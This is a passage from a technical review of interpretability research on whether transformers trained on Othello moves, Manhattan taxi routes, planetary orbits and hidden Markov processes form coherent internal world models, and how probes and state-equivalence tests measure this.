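Finding the empty squares is the easier part of the problem, since it requires no knowledge of flips. Nanda and colleagues traced this part of the computation through the weights. Each head multiplies what it collects by two fixed matrices, $V_h$ and $O_h$, and adds the result to the residual stream. If $e_m$ is the vector for move $m$, the signal that head $h$ sends to later positions points along

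$$\text{played}_h(m) = e_m V_h O_h.$$

If the heads mark squares as played, this vector should point away from the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. In the first layer, the average cosine similarity between the two over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite directions.

The activations are consistent with the weights. A probe that separates empty squares from occupied ones was 76.8% accurate before the first attention step and 98.9% accurate right after it. Before that step, the activation contains only the latest move and its position in the move list, so the 76.8% presumably reflects how full the board usually is at that stage of the game. Nanda and colleagues also compared games containing a move to A4 with games in which they had replaced that move. The outputs of some first-layer heads differed between the two versions when the player about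 to move had played A4, and the outputs of others differed when the opponent had.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note on the same circuit, describes one neuron for each playable square in the first feed-forward step. The neuron fires when a player has just moved to that square, and pushes the activation away from "empty". One attention head carries the square played one move ago to the current position, and another carries the square played two moves ago. For older moves, the note's evidence is mostly the attention patterns. The neurons seem redundant, because the move's own vector already contains the same information. The note suggests that the model may have capacity to spare.

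### One rule for who owns a disc

Ownership is harder, and researchers have traced much less of it. In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager argued that Othello-GPT works out who owns each disc by adding up many independent heuristics. Their example concerns four squares, A4, B4, C4 and D4, which in their notation run down a column from the top edge of the board:

*If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

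The rule is a reasonable guess because a move to the top edge often traps discs in the column below it, and those discs then belong to the player who made the move. But the move may instead have trapped discs along a diagonal or the edge. The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the move, or on whether a disc at the far end completes the trap.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the note behind this example, starts from a position where C4 was undecided between "mine" and "yours" after the first layer and correct after the second. One neuron in the second layer contributed about 37% of the change. About 60% of that neuron's activity came from the move to A4, so the rule accounts for a little over a fifth of the change. Two other neurons contributed another 30%, and they also push several squares below A4 towards "yours".

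The note then checks the neuron on 50 games. It almost always fired on the move to A4, except in six games where B4 or C4 was still empty. In the five where B4 was empty, a first-layer neuron suppressed it. Three attention heads switch off this first-layer neuron if B4 appears earlier in the list of moves.

In another seven games, the neuron fired even though B4 or C4 was "mine" after the move, so the rule was wrong. Later computation corrected the mistake every time. The probe showed the right owner by layer 2 in one game, layer 4 in four and layer 5 in two. In the 50 games where a player moved to A4, the neuron fired in 44 and was right about both squares in 37 of those 44 (84%).

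Lin and colleagues also found that the probed board often wavers in the first five layers, with squares shifting towards one owner and back. They expect this if the model adds up many imperfect rules. But they read every layer with a probe trained on a single late layer, so some of the wavering could come from the probe fitting other layers poorly. A rule that explains a fifth of one change is also weak evidence for a claim about the whole board. They call the claim their best guess and don't rule out that the model has also learned a single compact algorithm.

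### From the board to the next move

There is much more evidence about the second half. Lin and colleagues call an arrangement that makes a move legal a board pattern, such as b5 empty, c5 "yours" and d5 "mine", and they count 1,036 of them. A direct count gives that total only if it includes the four centre squares, where nobody can play. The other 60 squares have 960 patterns in total.

Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons in the second half of the network that each detect a group of patterns for a single move, with F1 scores above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. Such neurons in layers 5 to 7 cover 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that detect patterns for more than one move raises the figure to 90.6%. If both percentages are shares of 1,036 patterns, 75.2% amounts to about 81% of the patterns that can matter in a game.

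Lin and colleagues then switched the pattern neurons off one at a time. In layers 4 to 7, this lowered the probability of the neuron's own move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is small, as one would expect if several neurons support each move. In layer 8, switching a neuron off raised the probability of its move by 15%, so these neurons normally lower that probability. They suspect that this comes from training on random games, which rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves.

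Other neurons respond mainly to the move number. Neither player can play in a corner in the first few moves, and corners and edges are more often legal late in the game, so the move number helps the model predict legal moves without working out the state of the board.

### An automated search for rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a November 2025 follow-up by Rager, Karvonen and others, fits a small decision tree to every neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Trees given the model's own board, as read by probes, did about as well as trees given the true board.

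When the researchers replaced these rule-like neurons with the predictions of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply, especially for neurons in layers 6 and 7.

A finer test used two patterns for each square, such as a diagonal and a row, either of which would make a move there legal. The researchers switched off the neurons whose trees respond to the first pattern. They compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with control positions where only the second one did. Results were worse for the 12 squares around the centre, so the table also gives averages for the other 48.

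| Effect on the move | All squares, target | All squares, control | 48 squares, target | 48 squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The abstract reports an effect five to ten times stronger than in the control. This is true of the strictest measures outside the centre, but the average drop in probability is only about twice that in the control. Even on the 48 squares, about two thirds of the target moves kept at least a tenth of their probability. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms must support those moves.

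The trees describe late neurons best, but Zhang found the clearest rules in the earliest layers of a six-layer model for the six-by-six board. Zhang trained transcoders, sparse networks that stand in for the feed-forward steps, and fitted trees to their features. Trees matched 58.1% of features almost perfectly in the first layer, 16.7% in the second and 1.8% in the last.

The two results are compatible. The studies used different units and different thresholds for success, and Zhang's trees could also test which moves had occurred earlier in the list, which suits the simple features of the first layer. Zhang adds that most of the unexplained features in the fifth layer seem to compute the directions and positions of flips. If the six-by-six model is representative, short rules are worst at describing flips, the part of the computation that the A4 rule is meant to illustrate.

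### Signs of something less local

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 post by Maar, looks for neurons that follow more general rules. Each rule specifies a square, a direction and a number $n$. It is true when $n$ "mine" discs in a line have to flip in that direction before the line reaches the given square, which is "yours". Every such rule is a case of the game's own flipping rule. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons*, Maar also identified global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and don't work by the kind of rules that paper's trees can capture. This partly contradicts the view that the model uses many independent heuristics, because such a circuit would perform the same function across the whole board.

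Cao and colleagues found general signals of whether a move is legal. In games that contained an illegal move, linear probes could detect the violation and distinguish a move to an occupied square from one that flanked nothing. A cruder detector, which needs no labels, measures how much the activation changes from one move to the next. It ranked a random move that flanked nothing above a random legal one about 76% of the time, compared with 60% for moves to occupied squares. These signals could exist without a general rule, however. A move that flanks nothing also flips nothing, so a probe could detect it by adding up the outputs of many local flip detectors.

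### Why the model can't replay the game

Othello-GPT can't work out the board for a whole game by applying the update rule $U$ once per move. In a transformer, the computation at one position can use what earlier positions produced in lower layers, but not what they produce in the same layer or above. Let $\ell_t$ be the layer at which the finished board for move $t$ first appears. If the model computed each board from the finished board before it, then

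$$\ell_t \ge \ell_{t-1} + 1.$$

Each move would add at least one layer, so a 60-move game would need about 60 layers, as Nanda and colleagues point out, but the model has eight.

The model therefore has to work on the boards for all positions at once, while those boards are still incomplete. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a case, at the eighth position of a game, in which attention heads settle the squares around d3 by combining board information computed earlier with the update from the latest move. The claim covers only the inputs examined, but the case shows how flips can build on one another without a full replay. It also shows why rules that are only probably right could be useful, since an incomplete board has to contain some guesses.

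This argument excludes the obvious algorithm, not every compact one. Some step-by-step procedures have exact parallel versions, and addition is a standard example. On paper, people add two numbers from right to left and carry as they go. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can find all the carries at once. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the binary digits in column $j$, counted from the right, the carry into column $i$ is

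$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \Big( a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i} (a_k \vee b_k) \Big).$$

In words, some column to the right produces a carry, and every column in between passes it on. For eight-digit numbers, this takes 36 checks, each covering one stretch of columns. The circuit is always right, and one line describes all of it, but someone who studied it one unit at a time would find 36 local rules and nothing that looked like an algorithm for addition.

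A move in Othello is legal if a straight line from the empty square crosses one or more opposing discs and then reaches one of the player's own. All 960 patterns are cases of this rule, with different squares, directions and lengths. A neuron in a feed-forward step has fixed weights and can't repeat the same check at different squares, so even a perfect parallel version of the rule would need many neurons tied to particular squares. The pattern neurons are therefore weak evidence against a general rule for legality.

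The A4 rule is better evidence for heuristics because it leaves out conditions that the real rule requires. But a parallel circuit may also contain false branches that later parts suppress, so a mistake followed by a correction isn't conclusive evidence for heuristics. A better test is whether the full set of rules has a short description. Similarly, circuit theorists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate the right circuit for every input size.

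Lin and colleagues report that the A4 rule doesn't carry over when they shift it to other parts of the board. A single neuron could hardly apply a rule in all those places, so it would be more informative to check whether other neurons apply the same rule to other columns. If most columns have their own version, the network has learned something close to a general rule and stored it many times, whereas different shortcuts in each column would mean the heuristics are independent. The answer may also depend on the network's size, since Othello-GPT may have enough parameters to store many special cases. Lin and colleagues suggest that smaller networks might have to find a more general method.

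### Do local rules count against a world model?

A network that computes the board with many local rules can still have a world model under the definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose. The definition requires the computation to pass through a representation of the world but doesn't restrict how the network arrives at it. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into a position on a floor plan and then turns that position into movement. If the network found the position from a hundred unrelated cues, such as the corner of a sofa or the light under a door, it would still have a model of where the robot is, as long as the position then determined the movement.

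By this standard, the pattern neurons support the claim that Othello-GPT uses its board. They respond to particular arrangements of discs in unedited games, and removing them most harms the model's predictions of the moves that those arrangements make legal. This evidence addresses a weakness of board edits, which may act through a path that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Heuristics would count against a world model if they led from the moves to a prediction without using the board. The neurons that track the move number are an example, and the shortcuts in endgames may be another. The model appears to contain both heuristics that use the board and heuristics that bypass it.

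The A4 rule does count against a compact world model, one that contains the rules of Othello in a form that applies equally to every square. A network with an exact flipping rule should not lose track of a disc just because the arrangement around it is rare, but a network that adds up many imperfect rules should make mistakes when several of them give wrong answers in an unusual position and too few layers remain to correct the board.

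## Whether the model treats the same board as the same state

If a network worked out every Othello board exactly, it would make the same predictions after any two move sequences that reach the same position with the same player to move. Its predictions might differ between the two sequences if it instead adds up imperfect rules about particular moves.

Two different Othello openings can lead to the same board. Black can play d3, White c3 and Black c4, or Black can play c4 first and d3 last. In either order, each move flips the disc on d4, and Black ends up with discs on c4, d3, d4, d5 and e4 against White's c3 and e5. White can now play only c5 or e3. A model is coherent if it accepts the same continuations after both openings, through the rest of the game and not only for the next move, and if it also tells different positions apart by accepting some continuation after one that it rejects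 after the other.

### States as sets of continuations

A model can correctly predict which moves are legal next and still confuse two states. For example, a walker in a corridor with five positions starts at position 1 and can go left (L), go right (R) or stay, except that L is illegal at position 1 and R at position 5. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a model that confused them would still predict the legal next moves correctly. The difference between positions 2 and 3 appears only after two moves, because LL is legal from 3 but not from 2.

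The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, defines a state using this idea. Two sequences are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. In the corridor, R and RRL are equivalent because both lead to position 2. The corridor is a finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The smallest automaton that accepts exactly the legal sequences has one state for each class of equivalent sequences. For any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other.

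Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built two measures on this theorem. They first show that a model with no information about the board can score almost perfectly on a next-move test. Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They also prove that a model whose next-move predictions are right after every possible sequence has recovered the whole automaton, but a nearly perfect score doesn't imply a nearly correct set of states.

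### Compression and distinction

Language models give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if its probability is above a threshold, usually 1%. Their compression test takes two move sequences that lead to the same state. They sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first sequence, then check whether the model also accepts every move in those continuations after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects any move.

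The distinction test takes sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states. Let $T$ be the set of continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and $M$ the set that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Let $\partial T$ and $\partial M$ contain only the continuations that separate the two sequences at their last move. With $s_1$ leading to position 3 of the corridor and $s_2$ to position 2, LL belongs to $\partial T$, but LLR doesn't because its first two moves already separate them. The scores are

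$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\partial M \cap T|}{|\partial M|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\partial T \cap M|}{|\partial T|}.$$

Compression is a strict test because a model fails if it rejects a single move. After a three-move opening in Othello, 30 continuations contain about 1,700 moves. If a model accepted each of them with an independent probability of 99.9% after another opening that reaches the same board, it would pass only $0.999^{1700}$, or about 18%, of the time. So although a high score is strong evidence of coherence, we can't tell from a low score how incoherent a model is.

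Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to the two Othello models of Li and colleagues.

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model passes almost perfectly. Its compression test used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, so most of them probably came from the first few moves, although the continuations ran to the end of the game.

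The championship model's scores are harder to interpret. Expert players don't choose among legal moves at random, and the order of the opening moves may reveal something about who is playing or what they intend. An ideal predictor of expert moves could therefore make different predictions for the same board. A legal move that experts would almost never play also counts as rejected under the 1% threshold, which can lower all three scores.

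A detour test avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues let each model play its most probable moves, but sometimes replaced one with another legal move. The table gives the percentage of games with no illegal moves.

| Model | Replacement move | 0% replaced | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship | least probable | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
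| Synthetic | random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Synthetic | least probable | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

At a replacement rate of 1%, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one detour, and the championship model made an illegal move in 34% of games. Roughly three quarters of the games with a detour therefore included an illegal move. The adversary that provokes illegal moves in chess models exploits a similar weakness by steering the game into unusual positions.

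The two Othello models had already differed in earlier tests, although Vafa and colleagues describe their performance as similar. The championship model's top move was illegal far more often, and the best nonlinear probes got about six squares per board wrong on that model and one on the synthetic model. The probes ranked the models correctly, but the championship model's probe accuracy of about 91% gave little indication that a single unusual move would usually lead to an illegal one.

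### How the model responds to an illegal move

In an automaton, an illegal move leads to a state from which no move is legal. Othello-GPT's training data contained no illegal moves, so its activations might not register one. Cao and colleagues took randomly generated legal games and replaced one move in each with an illegal one, leaving the other moves unchanged. Some illegal moves were on occupied squares, some flanked no opposing disc, and some would have been legal only for the other player.

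A linear probe on the synthetic model's activations after the sixth layer distinguished illegal moves from legal ones with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen illegal move had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing would give 50%. Another linear probe classified moves as legal or by which of the three rules they broke. It was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and was least accurate on moves to occupied squares.

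Their label-free detector compares the step length, which is how far the activation $z$ moves between consecutive positions, with the usual length at that point in legal games:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step length in legal games. The detector's score is high when steps are shorter in the four positions starting at the suspect move than in the four before it. Its AUROC was about 0.68. Computing the steps from sparse autoencoder features raised this to 0.75 for the best of eight types.

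These results are modest. At the best threshold for the original activations, the detector flags about 66% of illegal moves but also 32% of legal ones. Its score also depends on the moves after the illegal one, which come from the original game and may not be legal on the altered board, so it may respond partly to a disruption that lasts several moves. Violations are detectable, but Cao and colleagues haven't tested whether changing the activations in these ways affects the model's predictions, so the results don't show that the model uses this information.

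They also found that 115 of 1,000 games sampled from the synthetic model contained an illegal move. Vafa and colleagues' threshold excludes illegal moves that the model gives a probability below 1%. The model's coherence is close to perfect for moves above that threshold, but not for every move it might generate.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate models on shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence gives a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", and the model learns to predict the next turn. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

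| Training routes | Top turn is legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Linear probes could usually find the taxi's position, and the turn the model ranked highest was almost always legal. For new pairs of intersections, 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest. But all three models often failed the compression test. The models trained on shortest routes also did badly on the detour test. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns at random, only 8% of the routes from the model trained without traffic were valid. The random-walk model was much more robust, but when they replaced 75% of its turns with the least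 probable legal ones, only 51% of its routes were valid.

Vafa and colleagues sampled the models' routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and drew the map those routes imply. Their algorithm uses real streets wherever possible. When a route contains an impossible turn, the algorithm adds the false street that lets the route continue longest without another error. The resulting map looked little like Manhattan, even for the random-walk model. Some streets labelled northwest led east, and others would have needed flyovers.

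As a control, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same error rate as the model's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model was not just making occasional mistakes in writing down turns from a correct map. But this control doesn't cover a driver who has an accurate map and loses track of where they are. Such a driver would keep taking turns that fit the wrong intersection, and the reconstruction algorithm might have to add a long false street to explain them.

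### A wrong map or a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the position in the activations, moving it between two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but needed different turns. The model chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the edit used the direction for a random intersection.

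The model also represents where the streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction to the activations and gave the model a turn. For 76.6% of the streets tested, the correct next intersection had the largest increase among 4,516 candidates. So a map reconstructed from the model's routes can look wrong even though the model contains a largely accurate one.

Their most direct evidence about coherence comes from the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection, the activations showed the correct intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, making the continuations longer, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The activations still showed the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases. Vafa and colleagues'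 results fit this account, because the random-walk model scored 100% on compression when they compared only the next turn.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to interference between the directions for the 4,516 intersections, which overlap because they mostly lie within 244 dimensions. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the correct intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger than it. Points at least 60 turns into a ride and at least 20 turns from the destination make up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of the rides used to draw the map, where they account for 57.4% of the failures. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

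This is strong evidence that the random-walk model's map is much better than its reconstructed streets suggest. But the model still isn't coherent, because it can accept a continuation after one route and reject it after another route to the same place. Strengthening the position signal left almost a third of the pairs failing, so interference in that signal may not fully explain the failures, or the edit may remove only part of the interference.

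The same defence doesn't apply to the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained without traffic and 17.1% in the one trained with it. It is unclear why Vafa and colleagues' probes were more than 90% accurate on these models, though Beckmann and colleagues used a simpler method, which compares each activation with the average for every intersection.

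### What a model assumes on a new task

The compression and distinction tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a model carries over to new tasks. They call this the model's inductive bias, meaning the kind of function it tends to learn when many functions fit the data.

For Othello, they assigned each board a label of 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on 100 labelled sequences. They then recorded the labels it gave to other sequences. No label is correct for a board that wasn't in the small dataset, but a model that generalises from the board should give the same label to every sequence that leads to it. They repeated this with 100 datasets. If $\phi(x)$ is the board after sequence $x$ and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's label, the two scores are

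$$P\big(\hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - P\big(\hat{y}(x) = \hat{y}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big),$$

rescaled so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect result.

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.703 for giving the same board the same label and 0.624 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the model more likely to generalise from the board, and made it worse at distinguishing boards. In four other designs, training raised the same-board score but lowered the different-board score.

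These results don't show that the trained model fails to represent the board. Its activations contain information about the moves as well as the board, and fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels can use either. The test also covers a narrow set of positions, because Vafa and colleagues took all their sequences from 210 orderings of the same ten-move opening. They did this to stop models from succeeding just by recognising reordered moves.

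Learning to predict moves first helped much more when the new task was a natural function of the board. A transformer trained to say whether Black or White had more discs was 95.6% accurate if it had first learned to predict moves and 75.4% accurate if it had not. When the task was to say which half of the board held more black discs, accuracy was 96.5% with the earlier training and 85.5% without it. The model trained on moves evidently contains information about the board that is useful for new tasks, even if it doesn't rely on that information alone.

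### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. An automated search for a formula that fitted the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses and distances, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

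A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the model could not have learned the mass from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance then changed within an orbit, but the model still failed.

The failure seems to depend heavily on how the model received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated random vector for each bin. After training, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, too imprecise for working out distances. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that errors wouldn't build up. Their transformers learned to fit ellipses to the orbits,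 as Kepler had. When the researchers also limited the input to the most recent positions, the transformers developed representations of Newton's force.

There is more than one way to model an orbit. Given a long stretch of an orbit, a transformer can extend the ellipse without calculating the gravitational force. A test for Newton's state variables would count this as a failure, even though an ellipse is a compact and accurate description of the motion. A low score shows that a model doesn't generalise as a particular world model requires, but the model may be using a different one.

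### What training on legal moves requires

The same issue arises in Othello, because training rewards the model for predicting legal moves, not for representing every disc. Vafa and colleagues suspected that models group boards with the same legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at telling apart different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.625 when the legal moves differed. The other four model designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned models to output the board, the models often predicted a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves.

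Legal moves may not be the only cause of the grouping. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, and the comparison doesn't control for this. Grouping and accurate distinctions can coexist, as they do in the taxi model. For 91% of intersections, the intersection's direction is closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, but probes can still identify almost every intersection individually. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this arrangement makes the model more reliable, because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns does no immediate harm. In a smaller model they followed through training, information about legal turns developed before precise positions did.

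Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction at that step. To predict legal moves throughout a game, however, a model must distinguish them if they will eventually allow different moves. It never needs to distinguish boards that allow the same moves for the rest of the game. Once the board is full, for example, no disc's colour can affect legality. Lower accuracy from board probes near the end of a game is therefore not always a sign that the model is incoherent.

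The taxi model relies on positions it stored earlier in the ride, although a model could in principle meet this requirement by working out each position afresh from the list of moves, without storing precise states along the way. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from earlier points in rides of 27 to 34 turns, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Because later predictions depend on earlier positions, training should favor making those positions precise even when the next turn doesn't require it.

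Other training objectives require the model to predict more than the next move. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several future tokens at once improves compression on the taxi routes. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two models of the same size, adding the internal-state prediction raised compression only from 0.523 to 0.556 and success on detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

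The variety of the training data seems to matter more. The model trained on random walks had a compression score of 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, although both learned only to predict the next turn. The random-walk model was much larger, which could explain part of the difference, but an equally large model trained on shortest routes with traffic scored only 0.05. In Othello, the model trained on random games scored 0.98 with the same next-move objective, so training on legal moves can be enough for nearly coherent predictions.

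## Other synthetic tasks: hidden Markov processes, programs, mazes and permutations

A list of Othello or chess moves determines the board exactly, but most sequences leave the underlying state partly uncertain. Hidden Markov processes are the simplest example. Such a process moves randomly among a few hidden states and produces a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens. The best possible predictor has to track a probability for each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state.

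### One update of a belief

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces the letter for the state it is now in (A for state 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

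Before the first token, each state has a probability of one third. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, the observer first allows for the possible move, which gives state 1 a probability of $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.05$, or about 0.773. The observer then multiplies each state's probability by its chance of producing B and rescales the results to add up to 1.

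| State | Belief after A | After the possible move | Times the chance of B | Belief after A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

In general, if $\eta$ is the belief as a row of numbers, and entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and producing token $x$, the new belief is

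$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of the token.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each letter maps the triangle into a smaller part of itself, and repeating these maps in every order produces a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal from the process alone. They then fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The result supports the first two of the five claims, that the state is decodable and that the network stores it in a particular form.

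### Beliefs that the next token doesn't reveal

Belief geometry is a more precise prediction than board accuracy. It specifies how far apart the network's representations of any two inputs should be, while a board probe only has to choose among three states for each square. It also requires the network to distinguish beliefs that imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for some later one.

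Mess3 doesn't test this second requirement. If $b_k$ is the current probability of state $k$, a short calculation gives the probability that the next token is that state's letter as

$$0.114 + 0.659\, b_k.$$

The next-token probabilities are therefore a shrunken copy of the belief, so any network that predicts Mess3 well outputs the belief, up to a simple rescaling. Such a world model would not count as emergent under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition.

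Shai and colleagues' second process is a better test because many of its 36 distinct belief states give the same probabilities for the next token. The process produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who knows that a new group has just begun gives the next bit even odds, whether the group began with 0 or 1. But if the next bit is 1, the third bit will be 1 if the group began with 0, and 0 if it began with 1.

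The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). However, the researchers could recover the geometry only by joining the activations of all the layers. The joined activations contain several times as many numbers as a single layer's, which makes any linear fit easier, and the test on held-out inputs was done for Mess3, not for this process. The $R^2$ of 0.95 may therefore be somewhat too high, but it is hard to see how a network that kept only next-token predictions could produce it.

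### How much of the belief comes from recent tokens

A high score from a belief probe can have a simple explanation, as it can in Othello. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), 15 two-layer transformers learned processes with four hidden states and six tokens. The processes differed in how clearly each token indicated the hidden state. The table gives the belief probes' average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and correct probabilities, so lower is better.

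| How clearly tokens indicate the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probes on the trained network explained 78% to 93% of the variation in beliefs, but probes on an untrained network did about as well, and a record of the last four tokens did better every time. In these processes, old tokens carry little information about the current state, so a short history is nearly enough to determine the beliefs. Shai and colleagues have better evidence that training matters, because their probe's error fell during training, but they don't compare the probe with a short history.

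In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model generate ordinary-looking text while pushing its activations along one of eight directions. A hidden process chose the direction by moving around a ring of eight states, staying in each for about 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. A linear probe on this network predicted an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state with an $R^2$ of 0.49. To isolate knowledge of how the states follow one another, Jerpelea also trained a control network on text in which the process jumped to any of the other seven states at random. The control scored 0.41 when tested on the same documents as the first network.

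So most of the score comes from recognising the traces of each direction in the text, and only 0.08 from information about the ring. The two networks scored the same before the first change of state, when information about the ring is useless, which supports this interpretation. Neither the belief probes nor the controls test whether the network uses what the probes find.

### How attention builds a belief

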